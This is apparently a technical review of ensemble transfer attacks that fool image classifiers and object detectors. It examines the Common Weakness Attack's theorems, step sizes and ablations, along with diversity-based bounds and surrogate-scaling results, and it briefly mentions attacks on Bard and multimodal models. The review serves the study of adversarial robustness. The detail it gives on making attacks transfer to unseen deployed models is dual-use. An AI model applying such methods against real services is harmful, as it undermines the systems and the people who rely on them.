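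$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

Here $\|H_i\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures overall curvature. A common weakness is a picture for which both averages on the right are small. The definition has no threshold, so pictures with smaller averages fit it better.

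Both averages run over all possible models, while the attacker can measure only the surrogates. An appendix links the two by assuming that the models' minima follow a normal distribution around a common centre and that the surrogates are a random sample of the models. An attacker choosing between two pictures can then run an F-test, the standard test of whether one spread is larger than another. With six surrogates and a 5% error rate, the test favours the second picture only if the mean squared distance from the surrogates' minima to the first picture is at least about five times that to the second. The weak point is the assumption of a random sample, which fails if the target comes from a different population.

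### Curvature and distance are not independent

The proof of Theorem 3.1 bounds the curvature term in two steps. First, at a given distance from the minimum, the term can't exceed the largest curvature in any direction times the squared distance. Second, the Frobenius norm is at least as large as that curvature. The second step can loosen the bound considerably. If the loss curved equally in all 150,528 directions, the Frobenius norm would be about 388 times the curvature in each direction.

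The next step replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is why the theorem needs an assumption about correlation. The stated assumption, that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, is slightly too weak, because the proof needs curvature to be uncorrelated with the *squared* distance. Suppose half the models have curvature 1 and a minimum at distance 2, and the other half have curvature 3 and a minimum at distance 1 or 3, equally often. The average distance is 2 in both halves, so curvature and distance are uncorrelated, but curvature times squared distance averages 9.5, and the bound gives 9. Full independence would be enough, and Chen and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that curvature describes the shape of the landscape and distance describes its position.

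However, the gradient links curvature to distance from the minimum. Near a minimum, the gradient at $x$ is the curvature times the distance, so an image with a given gradient lies further from the minimum in a flat valley than in a sharp one. In one dimension, with gradient $g$ and curvature $c$, the distance is $g/c$ and the second term of the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}c(g/c)^2 = g^2/2c$.

| Gradient | Curvature | Distance to the minimum | Loss above the minimum |
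|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Flattening the valley from curvature 4 to curvature 1 makes the term four times larger if the gradient stays the same. The term avoids growing only if the gradient falls too, as in the last row. Chen and colleagues' argument works if the distance stays fixed. At distance 1, the same flattening cuts the term from 2 to 0.5. But the attacker moves the picture at every step, so nothing keeps the distance fixed.

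The theorem still holds if flat valleys tend to be far away, but its bound becomes loose because curvature and squared distance are then negatively correlated. For two models with gradient 2 and curvatures 4 and 1, curvature times squared distance averages 2.5, while the bound is 5.3. The correlation also weakens the advice that Chen and colleagues draw from the theorem, which is to reduce the two factors separately, because an attack that lowers one may raise the other.

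Sharpness-aware minimisation may avoid this conflict because it mainly penalises the size of the gradient, and lowering $g$ reduces $g^2/2c$ whatever the curvature. If so, it is useful for a different reason from the one the theorem gives.

It is also unclear whether the minima exist. Most of the surrogates are ResNets, which are piecewise linear, so within each region of input space the raw scores are linear functions of the pixels. The attack loss $\log p_y$ is the true label's score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. This is a concave function of the scores, so unless the loss is constant in a region, it has no minimum inside it. A minimum can lie only on a boundary between regions, where the Hessian is undefined, or at the edge of the perturbation budget, where the gradient need not be zero. For these networks, the expansion can at best describe a smoothed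 version of the loss.

### From closeness to gradient alignment

An attacker can't easily compute the distance to each surrogate's minimum, so Chen and colleagues look for a substitute in the gradients. Let $g_i$ now be the gradient of surrogate $i$ at $x$. Their Theorem 3.2 states that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} g_i \cdot g_j ,$$

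where $M$ is the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$ among the surrogates. They conclude that an attacker who makes the dot products larger, and so brings the gradients into line, also brings the picture closer to every surrogate's minimum.

The left side is an average of squares and can't be negative. The right side is negative whenever the dot products sum to more than zero, which is exactly what happens when the gradients agree. So the inequality can't hold in general, and the proof shows where it does. It starts from $x - p_i = H_i^{-1} g_i$, the many-dimensional version of "distance equals gradient over curvature", which gives

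$$\sum_i \|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; M \sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 \;=\; M\Big[\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|_2^2 - 2\sum_i\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j\Big].$$

The proof then takes $x$ to be an optimum of the whole ensemble. At such a point the surrogates' gradients cancel, so the first term in the brackets is zero and the theorem follows. An example with two one-dimensional surrogates, both with curvature 1, shows the effect of this condition.

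| Gradients | Mean squared distance | Right side of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the minima lie on either side of the picture and the theorem holds. In the second, the picture is at both minima. In the third, both minima lie one unit from the picture in the same direction, and the theorem would require 1 to be less than −1. Where the theorem applies, the dot products are therefore at most zero, and at that maximum every gradient vanishes. The theorem does not cover large gradients that point the same way.

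The third row is the usual situation at the edge of the budget. An attack normally pushes many pixels to their cap while the loss is still falling, and at those pixels the surrogates' combined gradient still points past the cap. The gradients therefore don't sum to zero, and the term that the proof drops must be restored. The right side then becomes $\frac{M}{n}\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$, which depends on the lengths of the gradients but not on the angles between them. Flattening also loosens this bound, because $M$ grows as the curvature shrinks.

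A simpler argument for gradient alignment does not depend on nearby minima. If two surrogates' gradients point the same way, one small change to the image lowers the loss on both. If the target's gradient points roughly the same way, the change also lowers the target's loss. This argument works at the edge of the perturbation budget as well as inside it, but it assumes that the target's gradient is similar to the surrogates' gradients, which the attacker cannot check.

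### The Cosine Similarity Encourager

Computing how the dot product $g_1\cdot g_2$ changes with the picture requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute and use a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues avoid them with a method that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018 for *meta-learning*, the training of networks that can adapt quickly to new tasks. The attack takes one small step on each surrogate in turn, instead of a single step on their average.

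With two surrogates and step size β, the first step moves the picture by $-\beta g_1$. At the new picture, the second surrogate's gradient is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$, with the Hessian now taken near the current picture. The total movement after both steps is therefore

$$-\beta(g_1+g_2) + \beta^2 H_2 g_1 .$$

In the opposite order, the last term would be $\beta^2 H_1 g_2$. Averaged over the two orders, it becomes

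$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) \;=\; \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x\,(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

So on average, the two steps lower both losses and move the picture in the direction that increases the dot product, using two ordinary gradients. This result requires the order of the surrogates to vary. The text describes sampling the surrogates, but the pseudocode goes through them from 1 to $n$.

The gradients of different surrogates vary greatly in length, so Chen and colleagues divide each gradient by its length. Their attack, the *Cosine Similarity Encourager* (CSE), then aims to increase the cosine of the angle between gradients instead of their dot product. They state in Theorem B.1 of their appendix that CSE increases this cosine if β tends to zero and a correction in the cosine's derivative can be ignored. The correction removes the component of one surrogate's gradient that is parallel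 to the other's.

Chen and colleagues justified ignoring the correction by plotting its matrix as a heat map. The values were near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, as in an identity matrix, which changes nothing. But almost any gradient with 150,528 entries would produce a similar plot, because each entry is tiny once the gradient is scaled to length one. The plot would look the same even for two identical gradients, where the correction removes everything. The angles between the surrogates' gradients are better evidence. The ignored part is smaller than the rest by a factor of about the cosine, and the cosines they measured averaged below 0.2.

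### The combined attack, line by line

The *Common Weakness Attack*, or CWA, replaces the downhill step of sharpness-aware minimisation with the Encourager. Its momentum version, MI-CWA, starts from the unaltered picture and sets two running sums, $m$ and $\hat m$, to zero. Each iteration then does the following.

1. It moves uphill by r to a raised point $x_t^0$, as in the first stage of MI-SAM.
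2. It computes the first surrogate's gradient $g$ at $x_t^0$, scales it to length one and adds it to the inner sum: $\hat m \leftarrow \mu\hat m + g/\|g\|_2$.
3. It moves downhill by that sum, to $x_t^1 = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t^0 - \beta\hat m\}$. Lines 2 and 3 then repeat for each remaining surrogate, starting from wherever the last one left the picture.
4. It adds the net move of the whole round to the outer sum: $m \leftarrow \mu m + (x_t^n - x_t)$.
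5. It returns to $x_t$ and takes the actual step, $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m)\}$.

Removing the uphill move in line 1 gives MI-CSE, which combines the Encourager with momentum only. The last line moves each pixel by exactly α, which equals ε/5, whereas MI-SAM moves it by the running sum. A pixel that always moves in the same direction therefore reaches its cap on the fifth iteration.

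Chen and colleagues describe β as a small step size, and their theorem needs it to be small, but they set it to 50. Because the gradient is scaled to length one, each inner step has length 50. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, that is 50/√150,528, or about 0.13 per value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. This is about twice the largest change the attack may make to any value, which is 0.063. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the first inner step alone would push about six in ten values to that limit.

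The inner momentum lengthens the steps further. The pseudocode never resets $\hat m$, so with μ = 1, $\hat m$ is the sum of 60 scaled gradients after ten iterations on six surrogates. If those gradients were mutually orthogonal, the last step would change each pixel value by about 1.0 on average before clipping, the full range from black to white.

The Taylor expansion behind the Encourager can't describe steps of this size. The theorem holds exactly only in the limit of small β, where the alignment term makes almost no difference because it is proportional to β² and the ordinary gradient term to β. Chen and colleagues tested values of β up to 800 and found that average success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the rise to the growing weight of the alignment term and the later fall to approximation error. By the calculation above, however, the approximation has already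 broken down at β = 50.

With steps this long, most pixels move to one end or the other of their allowed range. In effect, the inner loop computes each surrogate's gradient on heavily altered images, gives every surrogate the same weight and adds up the results. This may well be a good way to attack an ensemble, but the theorems don't explain why it would be.

### What each half contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. The six surrogates were four ResNets with ordinary training and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12. The 31 targets were 16 standard networks, 8 adversarially trained ones and 7 other defences, most of which clean or randomise the picture before classifying it. The table gives the average success rate for each group, in per cent.

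| Attack | Gradients per surrogate | Standard | Adversarially trained | Other defences | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum only) | 10 | 82.1 | 37.2 | 87.2 | 71.6 |
| MI-SAM | 20 | 88.2 | 43.4 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| MI-CSE | 10 | 96.1 | 74.7 | 96.6 | 90.7 |
| MI-CWA | 20 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 96.5 | 90.8 |

On its own, sharpness-aware minimisation adds about six points to momentum, and the Encourager adds nineteen. Combining them adds almost nothing to the Encourager alone. The combination (MI-CWA) beats the Encourager alone (MI-CSE) by 0.1 points on average, does worse on 10 of the 31 targets, and needs twice as many gradients. Chen and colleagues write that the two aims are compatible and that combining them improves the attack further, but the averages barely support that.

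When they removed momentum from all the attacks, adding the uphill step lowered the average from 85.8% for the Encourager alone to 82.5% for the combination. The combination did worse on all sixteen standard networks and all seven other defences, but better on all eight adversarially trained networks. With momentum but a budget of only 4/255, it again did worse than the Encourager on all sixteen standard networks. In that test, however, the uphill step kept its old size and so took up more than a quarter of the budget. Either a conflict between flatness and closeness, like the one in the one-dimensional example, or an uphill step that is too long would produce results like these.

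The Encourager's largest gain, from 37.2% to 74.7% on adversarially trained targets, depended on the surrogates in the ensemble. In another test, Chen and colleagues removed the two adversarially trained surrogates and kept the four ResNets.

| Average success on the eight adversarially trained targets | Four ResNets | Four ResNets and two adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 34.8 | 37.2 |
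| MI-CSE | 36.8 | 74.7 |

Adding two adversarially trained surrogates made almost no difference to success on adversarially trained targets when the attack used ordinary momentum and averaged logits, but it doubled the success rate when the attack used the Encourager. In a third test, which used the four standard networks from Dong's study as surrogates, the Encourager again gained only about two points on these targets.

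The likely reason is that the Encourager gives adversarially trained surrogates more weight. Adversarial training teaches a network to change its scores little when pixels change slightly, so its gradients tend to be small. When an attack averages logits, four standard ResNets can easily outweigh two such networks. The Encourager scales every surrogate's gradient to the same length, so the two count for a third of the total. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that in other attacks the remaining surrogates overwhelm the one that resembles the target. But an attack that weights every surrogate equally may fool each of them in a different way. It would then also fool a target that resembles any one of them, even if the models have no weakness in common.

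A simple experiment could help separate the two explanations. It would scale each surrogate's gradient to length one and average the results at a single image, without stepping through the surrogates one after another. If this did as well as MI-CSE, equal weighting would account for the gain. Chen and colleagues' experiments do not include this test.

In the ResNet-only test, the Encourager did worse than ordinary momentum on three standard transformers, by 0.8 to 4.9 points, although MI-SAM had beaten momentum on all three. Variance tuning, which again took about ten times as much computation, beat MI-CWA by about six points on the standard networks and eight on the adversarially trained ones. With all six surrogates, MI-CWA had done better, averaging 90.8% over the 31 targets to variance tuning's 80.9%.

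The attack can also be combined with others, such as SSA, which averages gradients over copies of the picture with random changes to their frequencies. With all six surrogates, the combination succeeded on 97.5% of pictures against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. With the ResNets alone, the combination averaged 94.6% on the standard networks, against 94.5% for SSA by itself, and did worse than SSA on all three transformers and on seven of the eight adversarially trained targets. Chen and colleagues still describe the combination as superior in this setting.

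### Cost, angles and landscapes

Each iteration of MI-CWA takes twice as much computation as one of MI-FGSM, so Chen and colleagues also compared attacks over a range of 5 to 50 iterations. MI-CWA had a higher average success rate with five iterations than the other attacks did with any number. The others were MI-FGSM and two versions of it that randomly resize or shift the picture, but not variance tuning or SSA. The main experiment has a cleaner comparison, in which MI-CSE and MI-FGSM use the same number of gradients and score 90.7% and 71.6%, so the longer search does not explain the gain. One practical drawback is that the Encourager must compute the surrogates' gradients one after another, whereas MI-FGSM can compute them all at once. In Chen and colleagues' timings the difference was small, at 1.0 seconds against 0.8.

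If alignment caused the gain, the gradients should be noticeably better aligned at the images the attack finds. Chen and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between different models' gradients.

| Pairs of models | MI-FGSM | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and surrogate | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Surrogate and target | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Target and target | 0.061 | 0.076 |

All three averages rise, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. A cosine of 0.032 is an angle of about 88 degrees, so the gradients of surrogates and targets are still almost at right angles. The first row may overstate the agreement among surrogates. If the average includes each surrogate paired with itself, those six pairs out of 36 contribute 0.167, and the average cosine between different surrogates is only about 0.02 for MI-FGSM and 0.03 for MI-CWA. Even a small cosine can matter in so many dimensions,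 since the cosine between two random directions would typically have a magnitude of only 0.003. But a rise of 0.008 seems unlikely to explain a nineteen-point gain in success rate, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether pictures with better-aligned gradients transfer more often.

Chen and colleagues tested the definition more directly, on the targets themselves. They built an adversarial example on the six surrogates, then ran a white-box attack from it on each target to find that target's nearest optimum. They plotted each target's loss along the line from the example to that optimum. The plots cover four adversarially trained networks, all ResNets or XCiT transformers like the two adversarially trained surrogates. The curves were flatter and the optima closer together with MI-CWA than with MI-FGSM.

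This is the best evidence that the attack finds what the definition describes, because it comes from the targets rather than the surrogates. But it doesn't establish the direction of causation. A picture that strongly fools a target may lie close to one of that target's optima for that reason alone, however the attacker found it. Both properties also changed together between the two attacks, so we can't tell from the plots which one matters.

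### A patch against object detectors

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on Google's Bard chatbot, a deployed service, and on object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a picture. The attack on detectors uses a *universal patch*, a single coloured square that the attacker pastes into every picture. The attacker can change the pixels under the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only part of the picture. The results are given as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections, so a lower score is better for the attacker.

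The surrogates were the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Chen and colleagues combined CWA with the Adam optimiser, built the patch on one set of photographs and tested it on another.

| How the attacker built the patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Average of six unseen detectors | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On YOLOv3 alone | 12.4 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 51.34 |
| On YOLOv5 alone | 34.2 | 8.0 | 41.1 | 36.10 |
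| On both, averaging losses | 8.1 | 19.2 | 37.4 | 31.48 |
| On both, with CWA | 2.3 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 9.85 |

The headline comparison, 9.85 against 31.48, includes the two surrogates. On the six unseen detectors alone, the gap is slightly wider, at 12.4 against 37.4. Four of the six are other versions of YOLO. The other two, Faster R-CNN and SSD, have different designs. Replacing loss averaging with CWA lowered the score from 34.4 to 14.4 on Faster R-CNN and from 35.0 to 25.6 on SSD.

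Chen and colleagues suggest that CWA found a weakness common to YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. They also suggest that loss averaging relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, because its patch looked like the one built on YOLOv5 alone, but the scores don't fit this. The loss-averaged patch worked much better against YOLOv3 and much worse against YOLOv5 than the patch built on YOLOv5 alone.

The CWA patch also beat each single-detector patch on that patch's own detector, scoring 2.3 on YOLOv3 where the patch built for YOLOv3 alone scored 12.4. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the CWA patch transfers better between photographs as well as between detectors. It could equally mean that CWA was the better optimiser and that the earlier patches were not fully optimised even against their own detectors. Scores on the photographs used to build the patches would help to distinguish these explanations.

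## The case for diverse surrogate models

A rival to the common-weakness view is that the number and variety of surrogates matter more than the search method. The ensemble is a sample of the models that the target might be, and a few near-identical models are a poor sample however well the attacker searches. Yao and colleagues develop this view most fully in mathematical terms. They advise attackers to use more surrogates and more varied ones, and to use simpler ones when the attack overfits. Experiments support adding surrogates, though with diminishing returns. Whether variety helps depends on whether the models differ in their design and training or in their outputs on the finished adversarial image.

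### Transferability error and its two parts

Yao and colleagues use the classification loss ℓ, so here higher is better for the attacker. Let $x^*$ be the picture within the budget that has the highest average loss over all the models the target might be. The *transferability error* of another picture $x$ is how far it falls short of that:

$$TE(x) = \mathbb{E}_f[\ell(f(x^*), y)] - \mathbb{E}_f[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

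They then split the second average in two. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, and each model outputs a number whose sign gives its answer. Let the loss be the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output over all models. Each model's error is its deviation from the average output plus the error of the average output. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero, which leaves

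$$\mathbb{E}_f[(f(x)-y)^2] = (\bar f(x) - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_f(f(x)).$$

Yao and colleagues call the first term *vulnerability* and the second *diversity*. Raising either one lowers the transferability error, so they recommend surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

The equation is correct, but a high loss is not the same as a high success rate. The table shows three possible pairs of outputs from two models when the true label is +1.

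| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Mean loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | both |
| −1.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | one |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | none |

The first two rows have the same average output, and the second has a higher loss only because its outputs vary more. That extra variance lets one of the models give the right answer. The third row shows a separate fault of squared error, which penalises a model for being too confident of the right answer.

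Limiting the outputs to between −1 and 1 removes that fault and explains the trade-off between the two terms. The variance can then be at most $1 - \bar f^2$, so diversity must fall to zero as the average output approaches −1. The loss reaches its maximum of 4 only when the picture completely fools every model, so that they all output −1 and the diversity is zero.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar split for networks with many labels under the usual loss, $-\log p_y$. Vulnerability becomes the loss of the models' normalised geometric mean, which equals the loss of their averaged logits. The earlier picture, with a margin of −4 on one model and +4 on the other, has a mean classification loss of 2.02, of which 0.69 is vulnerability and 1.33 is diversity. An attacker who averages losses tries to increase both terms, while one who averages logits tries to increase only vulnerability. Dong and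 colleagues found that logit averaging did better in all twelve of their comparisons, which is evidence against treating variance in the predictions as a goal.

The theorem also does not directly support the advice to use diverse surrogates. Its variance is taken over all the models that the target might be, which an attacker cannot change by choosing different surrogates. The choice matters only through its effect on the picture that the attack produces. Yao and colleagues prove another version for the surrogates alone, but in that version a more varied ensemble can have a higher average loss on the same picture, with no effect on the target.

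### A bound that falls as surrogates are added

The argument for a larger ensemble comes from a different theorem, which limits how badly the surrogates can misrepresent the whole population. It depends on how much room the attacker has to overfit. Yao and colleagues measure this by adapting Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_x \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\,\ell(f_i(x), y)\Big].$$

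Each of the N surrogates gets a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker looks for an image with a high loss on the surrogates that drew +1 and a low loss on the others. If such an image exists for almost every pattern of signs, $\mathcal{R}_N$ is large, and the attacker can find images that fit any quirk of this particular ensemble.

For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, Yao and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{R}_N$ is at most $(\sqrt{2l\log 2}+1)\,BT/\sqrt{N}$. Here B limits the size of the input, and T multiplies together, layer by layer, the largest weight norm in the ensemble. More surrogates lower this limit and larger weights raise it. The full result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

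$$TE(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}},$$

where β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). The Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$ measures how much the surrogates' parameters depend on one another. It equals 1 if they are independent and grows with dependence. If every surrogate is a copy of one network, $\ln H_\alpha$ grows in proportion to N and cancels the N in the denominator, so extra copies do not push the second term towards zero.

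"Diversity" here means the independence of the models' parameters before the attack begins, whereas in the split it meant the variance of their predictions on one picture. Yao and colleagues suggest that models with different outputs probably have different gradients too, but they leave that link to future research.

The bound is far too loose to predict a success rate. The transferability error can never exceed β, but with six fully independent surrogates, δ = 5% and the most favourable α, the second term alone is 3.9β. It takes 92 such surrogates to bring that term below β. The first term can be much worse. If a ten-layer network has a weight norm of 2 in each layer, T is 1,024, and the limit on $\mathcal{R}_N$ stays above 1 until the ensemble has more than 23 million members, even for inputs of size 1. The theorem still suggests useful directions, though reducing the upper bound does not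 guarantee a lower error.

It also assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues extend it to models with different designs by defining a broader distribution, such as all models with low error on the ordinary task. The attacker must still sample surrogates from this distribution.

### The experiments with 54 models

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small classifiers on each of three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used six designs, which were fully connected networks with one, two or three layers and convolutional networks with one, two or three convolutional layers. They trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The target was a ResNet-18, a much deeper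 convolutional network that they trained separately.

In the first experiment, they ran the momentum attack for 20 steps and recorded the success rate, the loss and the variance of the surrogates' predictions. Success and loss rose steadily on all three image sets. The variance was about a tenth of the loss and followed no common pattern. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising for fully connected surrogates, but for convolutional ones it fell with weak weight decay and rose with strong weight decay. Yao and colleagues conclude that vulnerability drives the result, which suggests that diversity, as the split defines it, explains little of it.

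The second experiment increased the size of the ensemble to as many as 18 models. Attack success rose with ensemble size on all three image sets. On CIFAR-10 the variance sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability. The result is hard to interpret because the fully connected networks were added first and the convolutional ones later. The target was convolutional, so larger ensembles also resembled it more. Adding the same models in random order would separate the effect of size from the effect of resemblance.

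Yao and colleagues tested whether simpler surrogates strengthen the attack by capping the size of the surrogates' weights. Accuracy under attack, averaged over six network designs, was 92.1% with the tightest cap, 77.9% with a moderate one and 80.5% with the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so simplifying the surrogates strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, they retrained three surrogates with a loss that shrank their weight norms by 1 to 21%. The momentum attack's success on five networks outside the ensemble rose by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The gain is consistent with the theory, but retraining changes more about a network than the size of its weights.

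### What happens as surrogates are added

The largest study of ensemble size came from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 64 public image classifiers from more than two dozen design families and attacked random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Most of their tests used targeted attacks. Success on seven networks outside the collection followed the formula

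$$\text{success rate} = a \log N + C,$$

where $a$ depends on the target's design and $C$ on other conditions as well. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points, and going from 32 to 64 surrogates gains no more than going from one to two. The formula must fail eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks the researchers had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep success from levelling off near that limit.

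Larger ensembles also improved success against defended targets, by more than 20% for adversarially trained networks and more than 30% for DiffPure, although Liu and colleagues describe their surrogates as normally trained. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a better search had barely improved attacks on defended targets when the surrogates were four ResNets with no adversarially trained model added. Liu and colleagues' wider collection may have included some of what the ResNets lacked, though the two studies used different targets and kinds of attack.

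The theory in Liu and colleagues (2024) does not explain the formula. It predicts that the gap in loss between the attacker's picture and the best possible one shrinks as surrogates are added, with an expected size of D/(2N) for N surrogates and D input values. With 64 surrogates and 150,528 values, the predicted gap is 1,176, but the loss rarely goes above 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent samples, because all were trained on ImageNet, and they treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence.

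The clean logarithmic trend also depended on the search method. It appeared with the Common Weakness Attack and with SVRE, which reduces the variation between surrogates' gradients. The ordinary momentum attack also improved with more surrogates, but by less. The researchers attribute this to *gradient conflict*: as they averaged more models, the gradients cancelled and their sum shrank towards zero. A small sum alone should not stall the attack, because the momentum method rescales each gradient and then uses only its sign. A more likely cause is that the direction left after most of the sum has cancelled is a poor guide. Either way, the best evidence for large ensembles comes from attacks designed to make the surrogates agree.

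More recent work confirms that adding surrogates helps but shows that improving the attack method helps more. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested attacks on multimodal models, which take both images and text. Its method succeeded 81.4% of the time with three surrogates and 60.0 to 74.9% of the time with one or two. Even with one surrogate, it beat an older attack that reached 46.2% with three. A faster version with three surrogates reached 71.7%, slightly more than the 69.7% that a competing attack reached with six.

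Larger random subsets are also more varied, so the scaling study cannot separate the effect of size from that of variety. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that comes closer. One of its baselines, CSA, attacks snapshots saved during a model's training. It used seven snapshots of each of four surrogates, which made 28 models but only four designs. Compared with plain averaging over the four finished models, CSA raised average success by 5.5 to 14.7 points, depending on the target group and the underlying attack. But SMER did about as well or better with only the four finished models. Its average success was within four points of CSA's in two settings and 9.5 to 11.8 points higher in the third.

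Using surrogates with distinct designs matters in other applications too. *RAPID* (2026) describes a defence for image-generation services that alters their output so that training on it degrades a competitor's model. Protection built on one surrogate transferred poorly to a very different family of image encoders. It transferred more widely when built on several families, though the evidence for this is mainly a visual comparison of generated images.

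### Agreement against diversity

Researchers who agree that more surrogates help disagree about whether to reduce or preserve the differences between them. SVRE, AdaEA and Chen and colleagues' Cosine Similarity Encourager reduce these differences during the attack. AdaEA filters out parts of the gradient on which surrogates conflict, while the Cosine Similarity Encourager steps through the surrogates in turn to align their gradients. Other methods try to preserve or increase the differences, for example by perturbing one network's internal features to create many variants, or by attacking each surrogate separately, as SMER does. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first group raises vulnerability and the second raises diversity, so each improves one term of their split. But the variance in their experiments was 10 to 100 times smaller than the rest of the loss, too small to account for the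 gains that diversity methods report.

Zou and colleagues compared both groups on the same four surrogates, two small vision transformers and two convolutional networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates in per cent on nine mostly transformer-based targets and eight convolutional ones. The last two columns give results when the attack also resizes the image at random.

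| Method | Transformers, momentum | Convolutional, momentum | Transformers, with resizing | Convolutional, with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| SVRE (agreement) | 37.1 | 51.5 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| AdaEA (agreement) | 44.3 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| Common Weakness Attack (agreement) | 40.3 | 44.3 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| SMER (diversity) | 48.4 | 54.3 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
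| NAMEA (both) | 58.7 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 83.7 |

SMER beat all three agreement methods in every column, and the Common Weakness Attack with momentum did slightly worse than plain averaging on convolutional targets. Zou and colleagues report 47.6 for AdaEA in the second column, but their eight individual results for it average 50.9.

The result supports the diversity camp less clearly than the methods' labels suggest. SMER updates the picture using one randomly chosen surrogate at a time. The algebra that Chen and colleagues use for their Encourager implies that small steps of this kind push the picture towards places where the surrogates' gradients agree, whether or not SMER was designed to do this. SMER also adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack. Because the two camps' methods overlap in this way, comparing complete attacks cannot show which camp's explanation is right.

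NAMEA, Zou and colleagues' own method, is designed to serve both aims. It builds on the observation that transformers and convolutional networks rely on different parts of a picture. When they masked the regions most important to a ResNet-18, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30 points, but that of transformers fell by less than 10. NAMEA therefore computes one set of gradients on the whole picture and another with the regions each surrogate relies on most replaced by noise, and merges the two. Without the second set, average success fell by 9.2 points, and without the first it fell by 7.4. NAMEA also computes 320 gradients per picture, compared with 40 for ten steps of plain averaging, so part of its lead over the simplest methods may come from the extra computation.

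Work on defence offers some evidence that gradient agreement matters. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes protecting a classifier with several filters whose gradients disagree, and argues that the chance of an attack transferring between filters is at most proportional to how much their gradients agree. The argument uses a linear approximation of the loss and an unspecified constant. That constant must be large for ordinary networks, since Liu's group found in 2016 that attacks transfer even between networks with nearly perpendicular gradients.

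*DVERGE* (2020) trains several models together so that their weaknesses differ. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred less and less between the models as this diversity grew. Two earlier training methods that also aimed at diversity failed to stop transfer. So models can be diverse in some respects and still share weaknesses. An attacker needs these shared weaknesses, so an ensemble of models with no weaknesses in common would not help.

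### Diverse models and a common weak point

The two views are compatible because an attacker can choose models that disagree about most pictures, then select a picture that fools all of them. Suppose an attacker has 100 candidate pictures. Ten fool every network, 30 fool only convolutional networks, 30 fool only transformers, and 30 fool none. With two convolutional surrogates, the attacker finds 40 pictures that fool both, but only a quarter of these fool a transformer. With one surrogate of each kind, only ten pictures fool both, and all ten also fool any other network. Varied surrogates are harder to fool together, but fooling them all is stronger evidence that a picture will transfer.

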